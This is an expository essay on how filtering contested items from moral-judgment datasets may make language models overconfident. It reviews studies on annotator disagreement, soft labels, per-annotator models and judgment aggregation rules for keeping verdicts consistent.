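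Other comparisons also find that models' moral judgments are less evenly split than people's. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how much of a respondent's judgment lies near an even split. People scored 0.6, while Claude 4.5 and GPT models scored 0.2 or less, even though these models agreed with people's choices relatively often. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier researcher tested models on the Moral Machine, a large online study of whom a self-driving car should spare, and found that larger models shared the public's preferences but applied them almost without exception.

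In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney. In 14 comparisons, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly, but the models rarely did. Rewording the coin-flip option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

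The same researchers also used questions from the earlier kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues. The models agreed with people on questions where more than 90% of people gave the same answer, but on several of the controversial questions, most models favoured the patient most people had not chosen. Models and people differed mainly in how they weighed considerations against each other. When everything else was equal, both nearly always preferred the younger patient and the lighter drinker, but many models gave more weight to drinking than to age, while people gave more weight to age. We would expect this pattern if models have learned which way each consideration counts but not how much.

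Newer models, like BERT, are sensitive to how a story is presented. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 2,939 Reddit stories and edited versions of them. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96% of the original stories. Retelling a story from a different point of view, with the same underlying conflict, changed 17% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 24% of verdicts across the four models. Trivial edits changed 7.5%, about as many as asking again without any edits. If two versions describe the same act, calling it wrong in one and not wrong in the other is a contradiction between two claims, which even a bare majority vote by the same panel would rule out.

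The changes were concentrated in the more ambiguous stories. When a model had first found nobody at fault, edits changed its verdict 54% of the time, compared with 9% when it had blamed the other person. These categories come from the models' own verdicts rather than human votes, so they are only a rough guide to which stories people would dispute. Shafiei and colleagues found a different kind of instability, in which models made choices that harmed a person 4.4 percentage points more often when they had to work out the person's race and gender from a puzzle than when they were told.

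Two findings suggest that tests like these may understate what models can do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave models a story without asking for a verdict. The models gave no verdict in 21% of cases, compared with 2% or less under two formats that required one. The share of replies that blamed only the storyteller fell from 38% to 9%. A model that sounds certain when it must choose a label may give more qualified advice in ordinary conversation, though vague advice does not tell the user that people disagree.

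*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting a model to predict how annotators would vote: asking it directly what percentage would choose a label, and asking it many times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On the most divided items, the direct question gave the better prediction in 98% of comparisons. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, not moral dilemmas. Still, a model that always gives the same verdict might estimate the split reasonably well if asked.

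None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Training on items with high or low agreement

To find out what filtering does to a model, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training items. The early experiments of this kind used language tasks rather than moral judgments. In *Noise or additional information?*, Jamison and Gurevych (2015) compared training on all items with training after dropping the most contested ones, across five tasks. They also tried a stricter filter on four of the tasks. The test items stayed the same. The scores below are either correlations with the human ratings or F1 scores, which measure correct classification from 0 to 1.

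| Task | Dataset | Measure | No filter | Moderate filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting political bias | 1,041 sentences | correlation | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Checking word stems | 6,679 word pairs | F1 | 0.797 | 0.796 | not tried |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 800 pairs | F1 | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Tagging parts of speech | 14,439 words | F1 | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.771 |
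| Rating sadness in headlines | 100 headlines | correlation | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.326 |

Moderate filtering helped on four of the five tasks, counting the bias task, where performance improved only on contested test items. This is surprising because the filter had removed such items from the training data. The tasks measure performance by closeness to the combined human label, so a model can get better at predicting which side won a close vote without indicating that the vote was close. Strict filtering hurt performance, probably because it left too few examples.

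*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) reports a better-controlled experiment on offensive language. Five people judged whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. The researchers then trained BERT on equal numbers of tweets with unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two votes, with each group split evenly between offensive and inoffensive tweets.

| Training tweets | Number | F1 on mixed test tweets |
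|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| Four to one | 900 | 0.734 |
| Three to two | 900 | 0.639 |
| Three to two, with random labels | 900 | 0.505 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| All three kinds | 2,700 | 0.745 |

A four-of-five filter would keep the 1,800 tweets in the fifth row. Training on these produced a slightly better model than training on all 2,700, so on this task the filter shrank the training set by a third without reducing accuracy. The closely split tweets still contained some useful signal, because training on their real labels worked far better than training on random ones. But training on split tweets did not help much with labeling split tweets, where the model trained only on them scored 0.567 and the model trained on the filtered set scored 0.574.

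This is good evidence that a developer who wants a model to predict majority verdicts can filter moderately without much loss. It doesn't show that such a model handles disagreement well. Keeping contested items in the training data may not be enough to teach a model to recognize disagreement. In preliminary experiments, Leonardelli and colleagues trained BERT specifically to tell ambiguous tweets from clear ones, and it did poorly.

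The kidney study comes closest to a moral version of these experiments. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten further decisions from each person. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77% on choices between two patients, and from 45% to 66% when a coin flip was a third option. None of the models chose the coin flip before training, but they often did afterwards.

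But more than 60% of the models' coin flips were on decisions where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people made. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that training did not teach the models when indecision is appropriate. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the models saw descriptions of the patients but not of the person deciding. If, on every question, 30% of people flipped a coin, a model that flipped at random 30% of the time would match the human share, but 70% of its coin flips would be on decisions where the person had picked a patient.

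The experiment suggests that a model can learn to use an "undecided" answer when its training data contain one. It does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on only the high-agreement questions.

### How filtering test data raises scores

Filtering a test set changes a model's score even if the model stays the same. The model that Leonardelli and colleagues trained on filtered data scored 0.755 on test tweets with all levels of annotator agreement. It averaged about 0.81 on just the tweets where annotators agreed unanimously or four to one.

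They then looked at OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most entries had scored above 0.90 at detecting offensive English tweets. Five new annotators judged 1,173 of its test tweets and split three to two on only 10% of them. The table gives the average scores of 81 competing systems alongside those of the researchers' own model.

| Vote on the test tweet | OffensEval systems (F1) | Leonardelli and colleagues' model (F1) | Best achievable match with the label |
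|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.915 | 0.860 | 98% |
| Four to one | 0.817 | 0.768 | 89% |
| Three to two | 0.656 | 0.574 | 66% |

The scores in the competition were therefore high in large part because few of the tweets were contested. The organisers may not have filtered contested tweets out, since Leonardelli and colleagues estimate that only about 12% of the tweets in their own much larger collection would split annotators three to two.

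Low scores on contested items are hard to interpret because part of the fall in scores comes from the labels, not the models. The last column gives the share of labels a model would match if it always gave the population's majority view, assuming that panels are drawn at random and that every level of support is equally common. On three-to-two items, this model would still miss a third of the labels, because the panel's majority often differs from the population's.

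That is a reason to leave contested items out of an accuracy score, but leaving them out of the test altogether hides other failures. In MoralChoice, most models would score well on the clear scenarios. On the ambiguous ones, the choices of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models correlated at 0.75 or more with one another, but at no more than 0.28 with those of a group of mostly open models. A test with only clear scenarios could give two models the same score even if they would advise people very differently on assisted suicide. It also would not show that a model changes its verdict when a story's narrator changes.

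### Is filtering the cause?

No experiment described here directly tests whether removing contested cases from datasets makes chatbots overconfident about moral dilemmas. Leonardelli and colleagues controlled the level of agreement in training data, but they studied offensive tweets and measured classification, not confidence. Russo and colleagues compared chatbots with human vote shares, but did not vary the chatbots' training. Scherrer and colleagues offered their explanation as a hypothesis.

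Chatbots learn from much more than labelled moral datasets. Companies first train them on huge collections of text, in which people argue both sides of most moral questions. Later training uses human preferences between responses, and often written guidelines such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. A guideline to stay neutral on abortion, or to give users a straight answer, could easily outweigh any effect of a filtered dataset.

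Filtering may not be the only cause of the one-sided answers. Dickerson and colleagues cite research in which language models fail to randomise their moves in rock-paper-scissors. That task involves no filtered moral labels, so these models may have a general tendency to repeat one answer. Ni and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, can also matter. They compared reasoning models trained this way with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On items where at least a third of annotators had dissented, the reasoning models came closer to the human vote shares in only 18% of comparisons.

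The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because Scruples, a collection of Reddit stories with vote counts, already contains the necessary data. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the majority verdicts for all the stories, a second only on verdicts with at least 80% agreement, and a third on a random sample of the same size as the second copy's. They could then compare each copy's probabilities with the vote shares on new stories that many people had judged. The third copy is needed to tell whether a difference between the first two comes from removing the contested stories or from training on fewer stories.

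## Ways to keep contested cases in the data

Instead of deleting an item that divides annotators, a dataset builder can store the votes, mark the item as contested, model each annotator separately, or use a rule that produces a consistent verdict despite the disagreement.

### Storing the vote shares

In the original example of the lie, the three judges' votes give soft labels of 2/3 for the rule, 2/3 for the fact and 1/3 for the verdict that the lie was wrong. Majority voting turned these votes into a contradiction, but the soft labels don't conflict, because each is the chance that a randomly chosen judge accepts that claim.

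Cariani, in *Local Supermajorities*, proves that this works in general. Suppose the same judges vote on every claim, each judge has complete and consistent views, and the agenda includes every combination of its claims formed with "and", "or" and "not". The vote shares then obey the laws of probability:

- No share is negative.
- A claim that is true by logic alone has a share of 1, because every judge accepts it.
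- If two claims cannot both be true, the share for "one or the other" is the sum of their shares, because no judge accepts both.

The agenda need not include all these combinations, since each judge's views determine the missing ones. Nehring and Pivato (2013) describe the same fact geometrically in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*: the votes on all the claims form a weighted average of consistent views, even when the majority's verdicts are inconsistent.

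The contradiction appears only when someone converts the shares to yes or no. Each judge accepts at most two of the three clashing claims (the rule, the fact and "not wrong"), so the shares of judges accepting each claim can add up to at most 2. Here each share is 2/3, and they add up to exactly 2. Rounding each share up to a yes replaces 2/3 with 1, which raises the total to 3, above that limit.

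Like the theorem about thresholds, this result requires the same panel to judge every claim. If three separate panels each unanimously accept one of three clashing claims, the shares are 1, 1 and 1, which no consistent group could have. Choosing the panels at random reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If two thirds of a population hold each claim and a separate panel of five judges each one, the three shares add up to more than 2 about 40% of the time. With panels of 100, this happens about 48% of the time, but the total typically misses 2 by 0.08, compared with 0.37 for panels of five.

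Even coherent vote shares leave out some information. A vote share is a plain average of judges' probabilities, where each judge assigns a claim 1 or 0. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), a philosophy paper on combining people's probabilities, lists two standard complaints about plain averaging, one of which is that it doesn't preserve independence. If half the annotators condemn both Anna's lie and Ben's and half condemn neither, each lie gets 50%, but so does the claim that both were wrong, which nobody could work out from the two separate shares.

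The other complaint is that the result depends on whether the judges' answers are averaged before or after the judges learn a new fact. Suppose it turns out that the lie in the original example prevented no serious harm. Half of the judges who already believed this condemn the lie. But if Judge 2, who accepts the rule, also accepts the correction, he or she will condemn the lie too, and the share will rise to two thirds of all the judges. A builder who stores each annotator's answers under an anonymous number, and not just the totals, can at least see that Judge 2 accepted the rule.

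### Training on vote shares

Suppose a share *s* of annotators call an act wrong, and a model gives "wrong" a probability of *q*. The usual loss function for soft labels is

loss = −*s* log *q* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*).

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability of "wrong" equals the share of annotators who say "wrong". If that share is 60%, a model that predicts 60% has a loss of 0.67 (using natural logarithms), and one that predicts 99% has a loss of 1.85. If the dataset records only the majority label, the target becomes 100%, and the same predictions have losses of 0.51 and 0.01. Majority labels therefore favour near-certainty about an act that divides people.

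Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of training on three datasets. The datasets cover whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and what an ambiguous picture shows. Soft labels improved accuracy from 52% to 55% on the first and made no clear difference on the others. They also brought the models' probabilities closer to the vote shares on all three, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the two match. Singh and colleagues report an average improvement of 32% on this measure, but the improvements calculated from their results table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

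On the sentence task, the correlation between the resulting models' uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement rose from 0.13 to 0.28. This is still weak, so the paper's description of the models as "uncertain precisely where humans are" is too strong.

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment in that dialect was sexist. The annotators split on 34% of the comments. Training on soft labels hardly changed how well two language models predicted the majority verdict. In seven of eight comparisons, soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators on contested comments, but in six of the eight they took the models further away on unanimous ones. Apparently the models learned to be less certain in general more than they learned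 which comments people disagree on.

In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments that leave a step unstated, soft labels helped most on the disputed items. A model trained on soft labels found 71% of the examples where the argument was only implicit, compared with 61% for one trained on majority labels. Annotators disagreed most on these examples, and majority voting had tended to label them as containing no such argument. The comparison is preliminary because the two models also had different training objectives.

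The main drawback of soft labels is that accurate vote shares require many annotators per item. But soft labels still helped on the politeness dataset, which had about seven annotators per item, so a developer who only wants to train a model may not need 100.

### A "contested" label

A dataset builder who wants categorical labels can add a third category for contested cases. With ten annotators and a threshold of eight, an act gets the label "wrong" if at least eight judge it wrong, "not wrong" if at least eight judge it not wrong, and "contested" otherwise.

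The verdicts come from the same quota rule, so the same guarantee applies. The third label adds no contradictions, because "contested" describes the annotators rather than the act. It doesn't supply missing conclusions either, so a dataset could have the rule and the fact labeled as accepted but the verdict labeled as contested.

Labelling contested items instead of deleting them lets people count them on each topic, test whether a model mentions both sides, or train the model to give a third answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), for example, used both the low- and high-ambiguity groups from MoralChoice to test whether irrelevant material changes models' choices. MoralChoice annotators also marked which of ten common moral rules, such as "do not kill", each action breaks. These marks give some information about why a case is hard, which a "contested"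 label alone does not.

A "contested" label also keeps divided acts apart from those that nobody minds, which a default verdict of "not wrong" does not.

A small panel will miss many contested items. In the earlier pool of 60 clear and 40 evenly divided items, a four-of-five rule would label about 25 of the divided items and one or two of the clear ones "contested". The label is therefore reliable in this pool, but its absence is much weaker evidence that an item is clear, because about 15 divided items would also lack it. The label also covers both 50–50 and 75–25 splits, which is a reason to publish the vote counts beside it.

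This third category is hard for models to learn. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested how well models rank contested comments above unanimous ones. Their best model scored 67%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for a simple model based on word frequencies. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist. On most tests, its answers ranked contested comments no better than the simple model did. For now, the label is more dependable for building a test than for teaching a model to recognise disagreement.

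### Predicting each annotator

Soft labels record how many people disagreed but not who they were. A model can instead learn to predict how each annotator would answer. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren and colleagues did this for 35,108 tweets on seven topics. The 23 trained annotators marked whether a tweet expressed any of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and whether it expressed each as a virtue, such as care, or a vice, such as harm. They were not asked to judge whether an act was wrong. Each tweet had between three and eight annotators, usually three or four.

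The researchers drew a network linking any two annotators who had labeled at least 500 of the same tweets, and it split into separate clusters. If annotators in one cluster mark harm more often than those in another, they may be quicker to see harm, or their tweets may describe more of it. It is hard to tell which, because the clusters have few tweets in common.

Ren and colleagues started with BERT, the small language model from the earlier experiments, which turns a tweet into a list of 768 numbers. They then added an "annotator layer", in two versions:

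- **Bias only:** the model gives the tweet three scores, for virtue, vice and absent, and adds three adjustments for the annotator in question. An annotator who often sees harm gets a positive adjustment for vice. For 23 annotators this takes only 69 extra numbers.
- **Linear:** the model reduces the tweet to 256 features, and each annotator has a separate set of weights for turning these into the three scores. Two annotators can then respond differently to the same features of a tweet, instead of just using the labels more or less freely.

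They trained a separate model for each moral concern and tested it on new tweets labeled by the same annotators. The table gives F1 scores for predicting individual annotators' answers.

| Moral concern | BERT alone | Bias only | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Care | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.751 |
| Fairness | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Loyalty | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.700 |
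| Purity | 0.563 | 0.627 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.728 |

BERT alone predicts the same answer for every annotator, so it is wrong about at least one of them whenever they disagree. The gains over BERT alone show that much of the disagreement is predictable and therefore not random carelessness. They were largest for authority and purity, where agreement was comparatively low.

Annotators can differ predictably without having deep moral differences. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned adjustments in the simpler version with how often each annotator used each label, and the model did about as well. The simpler version's gain may therefore reflect little more than some people applying labels more readily than others. The linear version's larger gain is better evidence that annotators read tweets differently, but the researchers had no information about the annotators' politics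 or backgrounds to help explain how.

The method was much worse at producing one answer per tweet. To get one, the researchers had the model predict all 23 annotators' answers, averaged the probabilities and chose the most likely label. The bias-only version matched the combined human labels about as well as BERT trained directly on them, but the linear version did substantially worse. Ren and colleagues blame gaps in the data, because the model had to guess how annotators would label tweets on topics those annotators had never seen. They acknowledge that they have no good way to turn the predictions into a single label.

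Predicted votes could in principle solve the problem of rotating panels. If a model could predict how all 23 people would judge every item, every item would have the same panel, and a high enough threshold would guarantee consistency. But the predictions would have to be accurate and each predicted annotator would have to be consistent, and ordinary training ensures neither.

Predicting each annotator's answers seems to help with predicting vote shares. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted disagreement about irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence implies another. The top three systems all predicted each annotator's answers first, then calculated the vote shares from them. The winning team found that examples of an annotator's past answers helped a lot, while age, gender and similar details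 made almost no difference. But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show that these systems can predict the answers of new annotators.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes a way to handle larger crowds. The model represents each annotator by a short list of numbers, so that people with similar habits get similar numbers, instead of using a separate predictor for each person. This lets it cover thousands of annotators who each labelled only a few items. One such method, jury learning, lets a developer choose the make-up of the panel whose votes the model predicts. The choice of panel is then at least explicit, whereas in most datasets it depends on who happened to accept the work.

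### Taking the questions in order

Some users need a verdict on every item and need those verdicts to be consistent with each other. A group can meet both needs if it doesn't decide each item separately.

The simplest way to keep contested cases is to vote in sequence. Under Dietrich and List's sequential quota rule, the group takes the propositions one at a time. If the claims it has already accepted settle the next one, it adopts that answer, and otherwise it votes. The result is always consistent because the group never accepts a claim that conflicts with earlier ones.

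Suppose seven judges vote as follows. The pattern comes from one of Cariani's examples, with the lie in place of letters.

| | Rule: a lie that prevents no serious harm is wrong | Fact: this lie prevented no serious harm | Verdict: this lie was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1–3 | accept | accept | accept |
| Judges 4–5 | accept | reject | reject |
| Judges 6–7 | reject | accept | reject |
| Votes in favour | 5 | 5 | 3 |

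If the group votes on the premises first, a majority accepts the rule and the fact, so the group concludes that the lie was wrong. If it votes on the verdict first, it decides four to three that the lie was not wrong. It then accepts the rule and has to conclude that the lie prevented serious harm, although five of the seven judges believe it didn't.

In a higher-stakes example from Dietrich and List, a three-member government decides to act against a country and agrees that it should act if and only if the country has weapons of mass destruction. It then infers that the country has them, although two of the members think the country has none. Deciding the premises first avoids this backwards reasoning, but someone has to say which claims are the premises, and that isn't always obvious. If the claims are that Anna's lie was wrong, that Ben's was wrong and that they were not both wrong, none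 of them is naturally the conclusion.

Dietrich and List prove that voting on the propositions in a different order can never reverse the verdict if the threshold is high enough for an ordinary quota rule to be consistent. The order can still affect whether the group reaches a verdict at all. In the earlier example, ten judges gave the rule eight votes, the fact eight and the verdict six, with a threshold of eight. They infer that the lie was wrong if they vote on the premises first, but leave the question open if they start with the verdict, because neither side gets eight votes. The order makes no difference at all only if the threshold is unanimity or the agenda has no minimal inconsistent set larger than two.

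Settling premises first, with a high threshold, seems sensible for a moral dataset. It supplies the conclusions that the accepted claims imply and leaves the rest open. The drawback is that a label can enter the dataset with less support than the threshold requires.

### Letting the votes set the threshold

A fixed threshold has to be high enough for the worst possible pattern of votes. Suppose 60% of a group accept the rule, the fact and the verdict, and the other 40% reject all three. A threshold above two thirds leaves the group with no view on any of the three, even though most of its members hold the same consistent view.

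Cariani's local supermajority rule sets the threshold according to the votes. The threshold starts at unanimity and falls towards one half, stopping just before the accepted claims would contradict one another. In the 60–40 case it can fall to 60%, and the group adopts the majority's whole view. With the ten judges it can fall to six votes, which fills the gap because the group then accepts the rule, the fact and the verdict that the lie was wrong.

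Cariani's rule doesn't always fill gaps. With the seven judges above, a threshold of five accepts the moral rule and the fact, but lowering it to four would add "not wrong" and create a contradiction. The group therefore stops at five, with no view on whether the lie was wrong. Cariani also defines a stricter version that accepts a set of claims only if the set includes everything on the agenda that follows from it. In this case, the stricter version accepts nothing. With the original three judges, where each clashing claim has two votes, both versions leave every question open.

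The stricter version has the same structure as a rule that the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed for deciding which probabilities are high enough to count as beliefs. When the same panel votes on every case, its vote shares are probabilities, so any rule for turning one person's probabilities into beliefs can also turn soft labels into verdicts. A builder who stores the shares can try several such rules.

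Under this method, as under others that don't treat claims separately, a judge may gain by misreporting a view. Cariani replies that the judge would need knowledge of how others will vote and a stake in the outcome. Crowd workers usually have neither, so the objection seems weaker for datasets than for courts or committees.

### Overruling the smallest majority

Nehring and Pivato propose that when majorities conflict, the group should overrule smaller ones in favor of larger ones. Suppose 40% of people rank lying as worst, then stealing, then breaking a promise. Another 35% rank stealing as worst, then breaking a promise, then lying, and the remaining 25% rank breaking a promise as worst, then lying, then stealing. Then 65% hold that lying is worse than stealing, 75% that stealing is worse than breaking a promise, and 60% that breaking a promise is worse than lying. No ranking can agree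 with all three majorities, so the group overrules the 60% majority, which leaves lying as worst, stealing next and breaking a promise last.

More precisely, one consistent set of verdicts beats another if, at every level of majority support, it includes at least as many verdicts with that much support, and at some level it includes more. A set that no other set beats is "supermajority efficient". With the seven judges, the group overrules the four who think the lie was not wrong, rather than the five who accept the rule or the five who accept the fact.

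| Method | Rule | Fact | The lie was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each claim | accept | accept | not wrong (a contradiction) |
| Five of seven on each claim | accept | accept | no view |
| Majority vote, premises first | accept | accept | wrong |
| Majority vote, verdict first, then the rule | accept | reject | not wrong |
| Local supermajority | accept | accept | no view |
| Stricter local supermajority | no view | no view | no view |
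| Supermajority efficiency | accept | accept | wrong |

The principle treats all claims as equally important. It can also leave ties, as with the original three judges, and on more complicated agendas it may not determine whether to overrule one large majority or several small ones. The median rule chooses the consistent set with the most votes in total, while the leximax rule upholds the largest majorities first.

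The median and leximax rules can give different answers. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example involving 17 judges. In a simplified version, 13 judges say that Dan's lie was wrong, ten say that Anna's and Ben's lies were both wrong, ten say that Anna's and Carla's were both wrong, and 11 deny that Anna's and Dan's were both wrong. The median rule overrules only the 11, and its verdicts on the four claims match 39 votes in total. The leximax rule keeps the 13 and the 11 and overrules both groups of ten, so its verdicts match 38. The two rules therefore disagree about whether Anna's lie was wrong, and the votes give no basis for preferring one rule to the other.

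Nehring and Pivato offer their principle as a fair way to settle a disagreement, not to find the truth. In the seven-judge case, the efficient label is "wrong", although four judges said "not wrong". If the dataset is published with only the label, readers will assume that most annotators condemned the lie. A dataset builder who fills gaps this way should record that the label is an inference and publish the 3-to-4 vote beside it.

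### Disagreement that is really error

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the vote shares are the correct target rather than a noisy estimate of it. One objection is that some annotators misread the item, and a soft label, which records the vote shares, includes their mistakes as if they were opinions. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time.

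If each person's answer is a slip with probability *e*, and a share *s* of people really think an act is wrong, the share who say so will on average be

recorded share = *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*.

Soft labels would make people look more divided than they are if some answers were slips. If each answer to a yes-or-no question had an independent chance of about 15% of being a slip, two answers from the same person would differ about 25% of the time. A unanimous opinion would then show up as an 85% share, and a true 70–30 split as about 64–36.

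A builder who knows the slip rate can reverse the formula, but has to ask some questions twice to estimate that rate. The rate also varies from question to question. In the kidney experiments, people almost never changed their answers on uncontroversial questions, so applying the same correction to every item would distort the clear ones.

Repeating questions can also help estimate how much disagreement comes from error. Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated 96 comments, and their annotators gave the same answer 93% of the time. At that rate, slips alone would cause three annotators who really agreed to give different answers on about 10% of comments. The annotators actually split on 34%, so most of the disagreement in this dataset was probably genuine.

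A check that takes more work is to ask annotators for their reasons. For VariErr, one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations supported its label. If an annotator later rejects their own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If they stand by it but a colleague rejects it, the disagreement is more likely to be real. This took four extra judgments for every label, which few builders could manage for a whole dataset, but it might be practical for the contested items alone.

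### When someone has to decide

The other main objection is that soft labels only postpone the problem. A moderator has to leave a comment up or take it down, and a vote share of 0.6 doesn't determine which. Even Bazaid and Zubiaga had to cut every model's output at 0.5 to compare the models' decisions.

Postponing the choice of threshold is still useful because the right threshold depends on the decision. If punishing an innocent pupil is four times as bad as excusing a guilty one, a school should punish only when it is more than 80% sure of guilt. A parent deciding whether to raise the matter at dinner needs much less certainty. A vote share is not a probability of guilt, but publishing it likewise lets each user choose a threshold, whereas a filtered dataset applies the builder's choice to everyone. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) describes a procedure of this kind. It accepts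 a claim if its probability reaches a chosen threshold and gives no verdict otherwise, but the probabilities remain available to the decision-maker.

Whoever turns the shares into labels also has to keep the labels consistent. A user who cuts every share at one half can recreate the original contradiction from coherent data. This may do little harm if the system only sorts individual lies into "wrong" and "not wrong". If the system also has to explain its verdicts by citing a rule and the facts, the user needs either a threshold high enough for the agenda or one of the rules that make the answers consistent.
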